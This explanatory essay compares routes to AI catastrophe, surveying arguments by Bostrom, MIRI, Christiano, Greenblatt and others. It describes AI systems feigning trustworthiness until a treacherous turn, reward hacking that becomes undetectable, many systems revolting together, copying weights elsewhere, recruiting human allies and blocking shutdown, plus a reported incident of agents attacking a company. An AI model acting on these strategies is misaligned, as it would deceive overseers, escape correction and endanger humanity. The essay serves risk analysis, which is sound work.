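# Sudden AI attack or gradual handover: which route to AI catastrophe is more likely

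## The routes to catastrophe and what separates them

Artificial intelligence (AI) already drives cars, trades stocks, operates military drones and works as a personal assistant. Some researchers think that later systems could end human control over the future, or kill most people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. People who share the worry disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen, and they usually describe the possibilities as "sudden" or "gradual".

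In one example of a sudden attack, a company trains a new system and at first lets only its own staff use it. The system turns out to be very good at AI research, improves itself for some weeks, breaks into outside computers and releases a pathogen before any government understands what it is dealing with.

Or suppose fifteen years go by and nothing like that happens. Power companies, banks and armies gradually hand their work to AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, until nobody could run the grid by hand. A late turn happens when, over a few days, these AI systems stop obeying and use what they run against the people who own it.

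Catastrophe could also come without the AI systems ever disobeying. Firms and ministries keep handing decisions to them because any that hold back fall behind their rivals. After some decades, wages, votes and protests have little effect on what happens, though no AI planned this. Kulveit and colleagues described this outcome in 2025 as gradual disempowerment.

### What counts as a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe here means the death of most people, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Loss of control counts even if people live comfortably, as long as they can never again change the direction of events. A disaster that kills fewer than half of all people and leaves the survivors in control does not count. A dictatorship that relies on AI does not count either, unless it kills most people, because a human still runs it.

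Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. Kasirzadeh counts any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, which could include a stable dictatorship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly, so the term also covers cases where people could still recover control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares the definition in an earlier edition of that report with the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and finds significant differences, even though large-scale consultation shaped both. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires checking first that they cover the same outcome.

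An AI takeover is a kind of catastrophe in which AI systems pursuing their own goals hold the decisive power on Earth and people can no longer stop them. The sudden attack and the late turn both end in a takeover, but gradual disempowerment does not necessarily end in one.

AI systems have "their own goals", or are misaligned, when they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Small examples already exist. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed there. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right without making the systems more accurate.

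Misalignment and loss of control are different. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers might keep a misaligned system in check through sufficient safety measures. Conversely, gradual disempowerment could leave people as a whole without influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

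### Three questions inside one

"Sudden or gradual" sounds like a question about speed. It bundles three questions, and a person can answer them in almost any combination.

- How fast does AI capability grow? At the fast end is an intelligence explosion: very rapid progress that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI.
- How widely have people deployed AI by the time they lose control? It may still sit in one company's data centre, or it may already run the payment system.
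- Does any AI seek power?

Uuk and colleagues use "power-seeking" to mean what theorists call instrumental convergence, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal with enough determination will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference. It would do so because these things help with nearly every goal, even if it didn't want power for its own sake. Whether real systems will behave this way is one of the main points in dispute.

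The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar conditions for any loss of control. AI systems must have the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Whether the environment does so depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what its operators permit it to do. A customer service chatbot has few such opportunities, but an agent with access to cloud computing could, for example, create new computing resources or copy its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to another machine.

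None of the three answers determines the others. An intelligence explosion could begin in a world where AI already runs most of the economy, and a company could in principle keep a slowly improving system to itself for years. Widely deployed systems may or may not pursue goals. Some of the literature makes these distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says loss of control can happen when people passively cede control or when AI systems actively undermine it, and allows for one system or many. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists whether the loss is active or passive separately from whether it is quick or slow.

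| Route | Growth of AI capability | Deployment when people lose control | Does any AI seek power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden attack | Usually very fast | Slight: one system, or one developer's systems | Yes |
| Late turn | Fast or slow | Wide, including critical systems | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Fast or slow | Wide, including critical systems | No |

Speed separates the routes less than the usual wording suggests. The sudden attack differs from the other routes because society depends little on AI when it happens, while gradual disempowerment differs because no AI is trying to take over. The table leaves out AI that hardly anyone uses and that seeks no power. Such a system could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and the deaths might amount to an AI catastrophe, but the attacker would be a person.

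### Why the late turn gets two different answers

Suppose two analysts both expect fifteen years of delegation to AI followed by a revolt lasting a few days. A journalist asks them whether the catastrophe would be sudden or gradual. One answers "gradual" because she is thinking of the fifteen years, and the other answers "sudden" because he is thinking of the revolt. The journalist reports that they disagree, even though they expect the same events.

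The late turn happens suddenly, but a gradual handover prepares it. This handover is the step-by-step transfer of work and decisions in critical systems from people to AI. It creates dependence, meaning that people can no longer run a system with its AI switched off, or can do so only with great losses. Nothing has to look wrong during this time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control uses Ernest Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly," to describe how people might lose control of an advanced AI model.

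In a forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter complained that the wording of a 2019 draft by Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, had led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was relatively low. That is one person's recollection, but this confusion is easy to fall into. A forecaster who answers "gradual" may expect either a peaceful loss of influence or a massacre, and we can't tell which without asking.

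### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, instead distinguishes two kinds of causal path. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a system far more intelligent than humans whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over resources to make more of them and removes people because they might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

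A scenario set in 2040 shows how the second path might unfold. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Each of these problems looks survivable alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts lead to market crashes and riots, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are busy with their own emergencies.

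Kasirzadeh compares the two paths by where the trouble starts and how it spreads. On the decisive path, it starts from a single source that reaches nearly every part of society, and each gain in computing power makes the next one easier. On the accumulative path, many AI systems each cause local damage, which spreads through particular connections (for example, from finance to politics), and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

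Historians might object that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region to become a global emergency. This only partly answers the objection, because the pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread widely, but the world recovered from it, and the accumulative hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh presents the 2040 scenario as a thought experiment and leaves testing the hypothesis to future simulations.

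The distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk does not match the one between sudden attack and gradual disempowerment. Accumulative risk ends in a sudden trigger, as the late turn does, but the trigger doesn't require any AI to seek power. Accumulative risk also ends in breakdown, whereas gradual disempowerment can end in an economy that runs smoothly without needing people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) conflates the two by defining "gradual or accumulative" loss of control by the critical event that sets off a catastrophe, then illustrating it with people who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. The accumulative path is best seen as a further possibility that the table does not include, a collapse that AI helps to cause and that leaves nobody in control, including AI.

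### What people would lose

The routes describe how people lose power, but not exactly what they lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Adam Bales, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, uses political philosophy to examine that question. He considers only cases in which AI systems actively seize power. He excludes cases in which people use AI to seize power for themselves, and cases in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and steer.

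He distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power means the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach, for example, has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent to it and benefit from it. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation, so that neither a democracy nor even a human dictator has a central part in deciding its direction.

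People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and flourishes, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People are not hungry and take no orders, but they have no say in almost all of what happens. Bales leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment. The case is also hard to classify under the definitions above. AI does not hold the decisive power on Earth, so there is no takeover, but people may well have lost control of the future in any large sense.

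Permanent disenfranchisement is the main thing that makes an outcome short of extinction a catastrophe, and both the late turn and gradual disempowerment lead to it. Incapacitation counts as a catastrophe if it kills most people, and domination counts if people can never escape it.

Bales also shows that many arguments for takeover are missing a step, because AI systems could gain power without people losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, but everyone else gains too. Getting from AI's gain to humanity's loss requires further claims, and Bales gives most weight to the scope of the systems' goals. A trading system that has to advise on one stock within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might have use for all of them.

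Two more conditions must hold for the AI to rule people rather than just take what they need. Force must serve it better than trade, which is far from obvious when people can retaliate, perhaps with their own AI systems. Its abilities must also fall in a middle range, because a weak system could not overpower people, and a very strong one would have little to gain from their labour or fear from their resistance. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of its best-known proponents, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He is sceptical that takeover will happen.

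He leaves for other work the possibility that many systems with modest goals, none of them aiming at control, might together push people out of important decisions. This possibility bears directly on the third route, and the argument about the scope of goals does not rule it out.

### Most likely, given that it happens

To call a route the most likely one is to make a conditional claim: if a catastrophe happens, it will probably happen in this way. The claim is silent on how likely a catastrophe is. The two quantities combine by multiplication:

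P(catastrophe by a given route) = P(catastrophe) × P(that route, given a catastrophe)

The chance of a sudden AI attack can be very different from the chance that a catastrophe, if one comes, would be a sudden attack. In an invented example, Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 per cent and the chance that it would be a sudden attack, if it came, at 25 per cent. Ben puts the same chances at 5 per cent and 80 per cent. People would usually call Ben the believer in sudden attacks, but Anna's overall probability of one is 10 per cent and his is 4 per cent, so she has more reason to prepare for it.

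Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of the properties that could let a power-seeking AI escape control. They rate loss of control as "weakly plausible" and stress that they use the phrase to grade the evidence, not to state a probability.

A route's conditional share can also change when its own probability has not. Suppose Anna puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent and the late turn at 24 per cent, or 60 per cent of the total. Better security at AI companies then halves her estimate for a sudden attack from 10 per cent to 5, which lowers the total to 35 per cent. The late turn's share rises to about 69 per cent, although its probability is still 24 per cent.

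## The case for a sudden attack by a system few people use yet

The best-known early version of this case is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom starts from two claims about intelligent systems. The first is that a system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not necessarily make it kind. The second, called instrumental convergence, is that a system has reasons to seek power whatever its goal is.

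Bostrom argues that such a system, whatever its goal, has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off if it openly defied them. He calls the moment when it is strong enough to win and stops cooperating the treacherous turn. Before then, it could behave in every test exactly like a system that shares its developers' goals. Bostrom imagines a society that watches self-driving cars and other machines become safer as they become smarter. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, but the trend eventually reverses.

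The wait before a treacherous turn might last for years, as in a late turn, or for only a few weeks inside one laboratory.

To win that early, the system needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world completely. Even a monopoly on a terrible weapon may not be enough, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not come to rule the world. Bostrom's argument that an AI might gain such an advantage depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. That lead hardly matters if AI takes twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it, but if it takes three weeks, the leader finishes before the rival has started.

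In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI becomes better than its programmers at improving AI, improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it. This could happen before anyone outside the project has used the AI.

### Why a large enough gap makes deployment unnecessary

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, hold the starkest form of this view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses people at everything, built with anything like today's methods. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a companion page to the book, compares the title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison. A miracle might save the friend, but nobody should plan on one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would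 most likely use up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal and wipe out humanity along the way.

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* sets out the steps. It first argues that AI progress will not pause at the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is much easier than enlarging a brain.

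MIRI expects any AI that can run a large engineering project to pursue its goals persistently, because such projects keep going wrong and only a persistent system would complete them. This persistence doesn't require emotion. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it changes its plan whenever it is blocked and keeps playing to win. To an AI that pursues its goals this way, people who try to change those goals or shut it down are obstacles.

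MIRI also expects the AI's goals to be wrong. Developers create modern AI through training and cannot write a goal into it or check which one it has acquired. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end until junk food was invented. Training an AI to give answers that people approve of could similarly leave it pursuing something that only coincided with approval during training.

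The last step in the argument is that such a system could win. MIRI imagines it as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than people do. Each week, they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects the system to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

An AI far more capable than people would not need to be widely deployed before it attacked. If it could win with technology it invented itself, it would matter little whether people had already put it in charge of their banks.

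MIRI allows that the attack could come later, though. In its essay, it expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively, and an indispensable AI is one people have deployed widely. It also warns that AI's growing role in the economy will make a shutdown harder. On this view, deployment affects when and how the attack comes but has little effect on who wins.

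*The Problem* claims that AI vastly outperforms every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. This became the main point of contention when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that the claim was false of chess, essay writing and programming, among other things, where years passed between the first competent system and one that beat the experts. A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole.

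The correction matters because if roughly human-level AI existed for several years before superintelligence, people could use it for safety research and defence, and everyone would know what was coming. One commenter estimated that a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

Another commenter replied with an analogy about raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, and however much its keepers learn while it is small, there comes a first day on which it could burn the city down. What they learned from the small dragon must still apply to the large one that day. The critic answered that such lessons often do carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But he accepted that the danger is real if AI systems are acting strategically, because a lack of trouble while they were weak would then be little evidence that they are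 safe.

The dragon argument, if right, is a reason to fear powerful AI whether progress is fast or slow. But it doesn't show that an attack would come before wide deployment, because an AI that took ten years to become powerful would already be in wide use by then. For the attacker to be a system few people use, a large capability gap would still have to open quickly.

### When the danger starts inside the company

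In a newer version of the case, the AI has a better starting position. It doesn't have to escape from isolation, because it is already in use at a company that does its own research with AI. Few people outside the company may have used the newest model, but the company already relies on it heavily to write code, run experiments and help train its successor.

Paul Christiano has become the most prominent advocate of this version. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and then a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarised the takeover that Christiano described in the interview. It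 has roughly four stages:

1. AI does more and more of the research at a leading company, and progress speeds up into an intelligence explosion.
2. A large group of the company's own AI agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere.
3. Billions of copies, each more capable than any person, take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet.
4. They overthrow the government of the United States.

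Häggström compares the second stage to a much larger version of a July 2026 incident. *AISN #79* reports that OpenAI's internal agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in that incident (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Christiano thinks all this could happen within six to twelve months, though he considers it much more likely not to. He attributes a possible failure to prevent it more to weak institutions than to the AI's brilliance. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, records his view that companies' risk assessment is probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. If a company did notice and held a model back, someone might steal the model or the methods behind it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano gave special weight to a form of this problem in which the United States decides that further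 development is unsafe but an adversary already has the technology. The government must then either let the adversary carry on alone or build something it believes it cannot control.

He also told the Toronto audience that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. A government would have only those months to recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said.

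Theft could put copies of an AI system in several countries while it still had few ordinary users. No single company or government could then switch it off.

### Has Christiano changed his mind?

For years, Christiano was associated with a slower scenario in which people hand most of the world's work to AI before anything goes wrong. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees" that together would be much more powerful than humanity. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

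In both the 2021 and 2026 scenarios, the danger comes from an enormous number of AI workers that people have put to use and can no longer overrule. In the 2026 scenario, though, these workers start out in one company rather than spread through the economy. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of matching or controlling.

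That is a real difference between the scenarios, but it does not show that Christiano changed his mind about deployment. The change he states openly is in his timeline. Dwarkesh Podcast's earlier *Paul Christiano* episode listed his forecasts for very powerful AI as 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. He now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to work by the evaluation group METR. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016.

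The new dates may be enough to explain the new setting, without any change in the theory of how AI would take over. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, companies and governments have time to hand most of their work to AI first. If it is one year away, they don't, and the only organisations that depend heavily on the most advanced AI will be the ones that build it.

### Greenblatt's longer route

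Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety and security group, gave Patel another scenario in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He starts from reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, a programming system might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

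Companies catch some of this cheating and train their systems not to do it. Cheating becomes rarer, but what remains grows more elaborate and tends to be the kind people cannot detect. AI also does a growing share of the companies' research. Greenblatt's middle estimate is that fully automating this research would fit four or five years of progress into one. Work that is easy to check goes very well. Safety work is harder to check, and systems that do it carelessly produce successors that are worse aligned and better at making everything look fine. People see signs of trouble, but competition keeps them from stopping.

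By the end, AI systems work in large teams throughout the economy, on technology that people hardly understand. Some teams have learned to cheat together. One team begins to seize control and others join in, using robots that people have already deployed. An AI assigned to report such plots might warn people, but either investigators can't make sense of the evidence or the warning comes so late that only shutting down the computers would help.

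Patel asked why an AI that cares about its score would attempt a takeover when it could break into the developer's records, give itself full marks and stop. Greenblatt replied that companies would protect those records and train against that trick, which might leave them with systems that plan further ahead. He added that if taking over the world ever became easy, it might be the most reliable way to secure the score, though he said it was unclear what would happen. Patel also doubted that AI systems from rival companies would revolt together. Greenblatt answered that they might have similar traits from their training or share a memory that people cannot read. By the end, Patel accepted that reward hacking could do enormous damage but still did not think a takeover very likely.

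In the main version of this scenario, the revolt comes late, after AI and robots are already everywhere. Greenblatt also offered a variant that starts inside the company, where the systems that train the next model give it misaligned goals and each generation passes them on. This variant requires far fewer AI systems to cooperate, since only those working on the next model are involved. Yet even here, the corrupted models may take over only after people have deployed them. Greenblatt's account therefore supports the claim that the decisive failure could happen inside a company, but gives much less support to the claim that the attack would come before anyone else depended on the system.

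### Getting power in the physical world

The weakest step in the case for a sudden attack is the move from controlling computers to controlling physical resources. A newly trained system has no factories, robots or army. The chips it runs on wear out, and making new ones takes mines, chemical plants, a handful of specialised factories, and the ships and lorries that connect them. People do much of this work, and they also repair the power lines that feed the data centres. A system that killed everyone in its first month could soon lose its electricity, and if people suspected an attack early enough, they could cut the power.

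The strength of this objection depends on what the attacker has to achieve. To survive, it needs working computers that its opponents can't all reach. To take over, it must also keep people from stopping it. To do without people, it needs machines that can maintain and replace everything it runs on. The usual replies answer the objection fairly well for survival, less well for takeover, and badly for independence from human labour.

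One reply is that the attacker can use computers that already exist, as in the third stage of Christiano's scenario. A society that uses very little AI may still depend heavily on computers. Payments, hospitals, phone networks and food distribution all run on software that an intruder could disrupt or hold hostage, so an attacker could gain a great deal of leverage before any of these services had adopted AI. But threatening to stop the payment system is not the same as running a country, and engineers can disconnect and rebuild computers, at great expense, as long as they can still organise the work.

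Another reply is that the AI can work through people, just as generals and heads of government usually wage war by giving orders to others. Gibbs quotes Christiano's warning that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether it was seeing an AI takeover or a government abusing its power. People could help the AI without wanting humanity to lose. Some might believe they were defending their country against a coup, and others might just be working for pay.

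A system that could earn or steal money online could also rent data centres, hire engineers and order equipment from ordinary manufacturers, all by message. This seems plausible for a small laboratory or workshop, but much less plausible for an army of robots or a private chip industry, which would take years, need scarce machines and attract attention. A large conspiracy is also more likely to leak as more people learn enough to be useful to it.

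Yudkowsky and Soares address an AI's need for human workers through a fictional story in their book. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gathers money and helpers, and releases an engineered disease. It does not try to kill everyone at once, because it still needs human industry. The survivors are short of labour and build more robots, which eventually make them unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares thus accept the objection's main point, that an AI cannot simply discard the people who keep it running, but in their story this only delays the AI.

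MIRI's essay offers a faster way out, in which the AI invents its own means of production. The essay admits that physical tests would slow this down. In simple terms:

total time = thinking time ÷ 10,000 + testing time

Suppose a hypothetical project would take human engineers 300 days of thinking and 100 days of tests. An AI working at ten thousand times human speed would finish the thinking in about 43 minutes. The tests would still take 100 days, so the whole project would go only four times faster. To finish within a week, the AI would have to eliminate about 93 per cent of the testing.

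MIRI thinks a very fast-thinking AI could avoid much of the delay from physical experiments. Space probe designers can tolerate few failures, so they plan carefully and rely on simulations, and such an AI could treat every project that way. It might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow quicker experiments and can multiply. One kilogram of machinery that doubled every week would exceed a million tonnes after thirty weeks. Living cells show that self-copying is physically possible, but not that an AI could design a useful new kind with hardly any experiments. Engineers can simulate a space probe well only because they understand the physics that governs it, and much of biology is not understood well enough for that. This part of the argument rests on a guess about how far thought can replace experiment, and there is little evidence to check that guess against.

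The objection is therefore strongest against the scenario in which everyone dies within weeks. It is weaker against a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working because the AI controls their money, communications and leaders. Bales's analysis of disempowerment fits this case, since an AI that still needs human labour has a reason to dominate people and a reason not to kill them. But its control would be fragile, because workers could stop running the power stations if enough of them found out what was happening and trusted one another enough to act together.

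The need for labour also affects when a system would attack. A system that lacks robots today could wait for companies to build millions of them and put AI in control, as happens in Greenblatt's main scenario. It would have a reason to strike sooner only if waiting were also dangerous, for example because its developers were about to replace it or a rival company was close to finishing an AI with different goals.

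## The case for wide deployment first and a sudden turn afterwards

In April 2023, Christiano told the Bankless podcast that if AI kills people, it will most likely happen after they have "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere", rather than through an AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone". He said that if all those systems then tried to kill people, they would succeed. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quotes this remark and his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead.

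The remark depends on an "if", and Christiano doesn't think the rest of it is very controversial. In a talk to AI researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that AI systems acting together could overpower humanity even in the futures he is optimistic about, which go well because the systems don't try. Anyone who expects a late turn therefore has to explain why people would put themselves in such a position and why so many systems would turn on them at once.

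### Why people would hand over so much

The talk describes a world in which AI runs warehouses, factories and data centres, makes most financial trades, writes most computer code, handles complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. This world could arise without anyone deciding to build it. Christiano told the same story earlier in the forum post *What failure looks like* (2019), where a country that slows down soon falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. A firm that insists on human traders or programmers also falls behind its competitors.

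As AI takes over more work, people understand less about how that work is done. Someone who puts an AI to work in a warehouse today must learn a good deal about how the warehouse runs, but AI can eventually do that part of the job too. Christiano says he couldn't explain how an Amazon warehouse works even now but trusts that somebody can, whereas in the world he describes hardly anybody can. People there can't follow the AI systems' decisions, so they judge the systems by their results. The decisions also come too fast for human inspectors, so other AI systems do most of the checking.

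He does not consider any of this bad in itself. His hopeful scenarios also include good AI keeping bad AI in check.

### Training that rewards the wrong systems

Part I of *What failure looks like* describes a slow loss of human influence without a revolt. Part II describes the late turn. Part II starts with "influence-seeking" patterns of behaviour, which tend to expand their own power, as a corrupt bureaucracy or a growth-obsessed company does.

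Developers train an AI by trying enormous numbers of small variations and keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence has a strong reason to score well, because high scores get it deployed. A system that aims only to do its job also has reason to score well, so developers can't distinguish the two by their scores.

Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for a great many goals, while few goals match the one the developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right goal before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear if nobody worked to prevent it, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if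 people tried hard to prevent it.

*What failure looks like* presents reasoning about what training might do and reports no experiments. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, went back to the post a year later looking for examples to quote and complained in the comments that it was "all very vague".

### Why years of good behaviour prove little

Bostrom's point about the treacherous turn applies here too. While an influence-seeking system is weak, it makes itself useful by giving sensible advice and earning money for its owners. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence.

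Some invented numbers show how little a clean record would reveal. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system seeks influence. A trustworthy system is certain to pass a year of checks, and an influence-seeking one passes 95 per cent of the time. After a clean year, the chance that the system seeks influence is:

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.19

Good behaviour is strong evidence only when a bad system would probably have behaved differently. The year of checks has lowered the estimate by about one percentage point. If influence-seeking systems revealed themselves half the time, the same clean year would have lowered it to 11 per cent.

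As in Greenblatt's scenario, correcting the misbehaviour that people catch may leave misbehaviour they can't detect. Christiano says that an AI trained not to hide an error by disabling a server might learn to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave only when nobody will be able to penalise it afterwards. He thinks it is unclear which it would learn. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that he disagrees with people who celebrate when safety training makes visible problems rarer.

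Yet Christiano also expects that researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of the danger in advance, if it is real. Some badly trained systems would be impatient. For example, one whose only goal was to control its own computer for thirty seconds would cause small, odd failures that people could study. He fears that developers would train those failures away one by one and keep the systems that had learned to wait.

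### Why many systems might turn at once

A single AI that rebels in this world poses little threat, because the others would stop or report it. The danger comes from what the systems expect each other to do. A joint takeover becomes possible for all of them at the same moment. Christiano compares this to a coup, in which each officer stays loyal as long as the others seem loyal and changes sides when they seem ready to.

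Suppose a hundred AI systems run a country, and each will revolt once it has seen enough others revolt. One will revolt on its own, another after seeing one system revolt, another after seeing two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first revolt then sets off all the others. But if the system that needed to see one revolt now needs to see two, only the first system revolts. An inspector who examined the systems one at a time would find almost no difference between the two cases.

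In Part II, the trigger is a local shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail or stop obeying. This worsens the original emergency and exposes other systems to conditions their training never covered, so more of them fail. Frightened people also make mistakes. Systems that had been waiting for a chance now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from keeping their jobs. Some of the failures may be plain malfunctions, and it could be hard to tell which ones from the outside.

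Ngo raised the obvious objection that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He wrote that the world's leaders could already cause an unrecoverable disaster by all launching coups on the same day, and that nobody thinks this likely. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, replied that something similar did happen in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement to act together. Dai thought today's leaders hold back mainly because a coup would get them little they don't already have. AI systems might see more to gain, especially if they expected people to take away their influence later.

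By the end of the exchange, Ngo had narrowed the question to how much power each system holds. He thought it would be difficult for enough of them to coordinate if each had about as much power as a company does today, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

The objection is strongest when different developers trained the systems differently, so that a bank's AI and the AI that audits it are unlikely to share a flaw. It is much weaker if both are copies of one model. It also assumes that some of the policing systems want people to stay in charge. Two AI systems that distrust each other might still prefer to divide the world between them rather than leave it with us.

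### Why people could not switch them off

An order to shut down widely deployed AI systems would have to pass through those same systems. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated forces, police and offices. Christiano suggests that control could even pass to AI this way without any visible disaster.

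Even if an off switch worked, society could depend on AI so heavily that using the switch would do too much harm. At Christiano's talk, a listener remarked that a failure of the power grid would already kill a large fraction of humanity, and Christiano agreed this was plausible. If hostile AI ran the grid, recovery could be harder than after an ordinary failure, because the AI might resist the engineers trying to restore power. Keeping the ability to manage without AI would take a deliberate and probably very expensive effort, begun well before anyone needed it.

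He did not think people had reached this point when he gave the talk. He said that if every system built with the methods of the time had turned against humanity that day, people would probably have been all right.

### Who ends up with the weapons

*What failure looks like* begins by rejecting the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Many readers concluded that Christiano was predicting something gentler. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, objected in the comments that the wording systematically misled people. A Vox article, for instance, had described the post as a story about highly persuasive machines. Shulman pointed out that by the end of such a scenario, any effective army would be robotic and controlled by AI, and even a united humanity could not defeat it.

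Christiano agreed that he hadn't made the ending clear, and that the post's phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. By "influence" he had meant control of the military, among other things. But he didn't want to emphasise the robot army, because he expected people to lose before AI could win a clean war against a united humanity. Readers who pictured such a war might think that unity and stability would save them, when these would only delay the loss.

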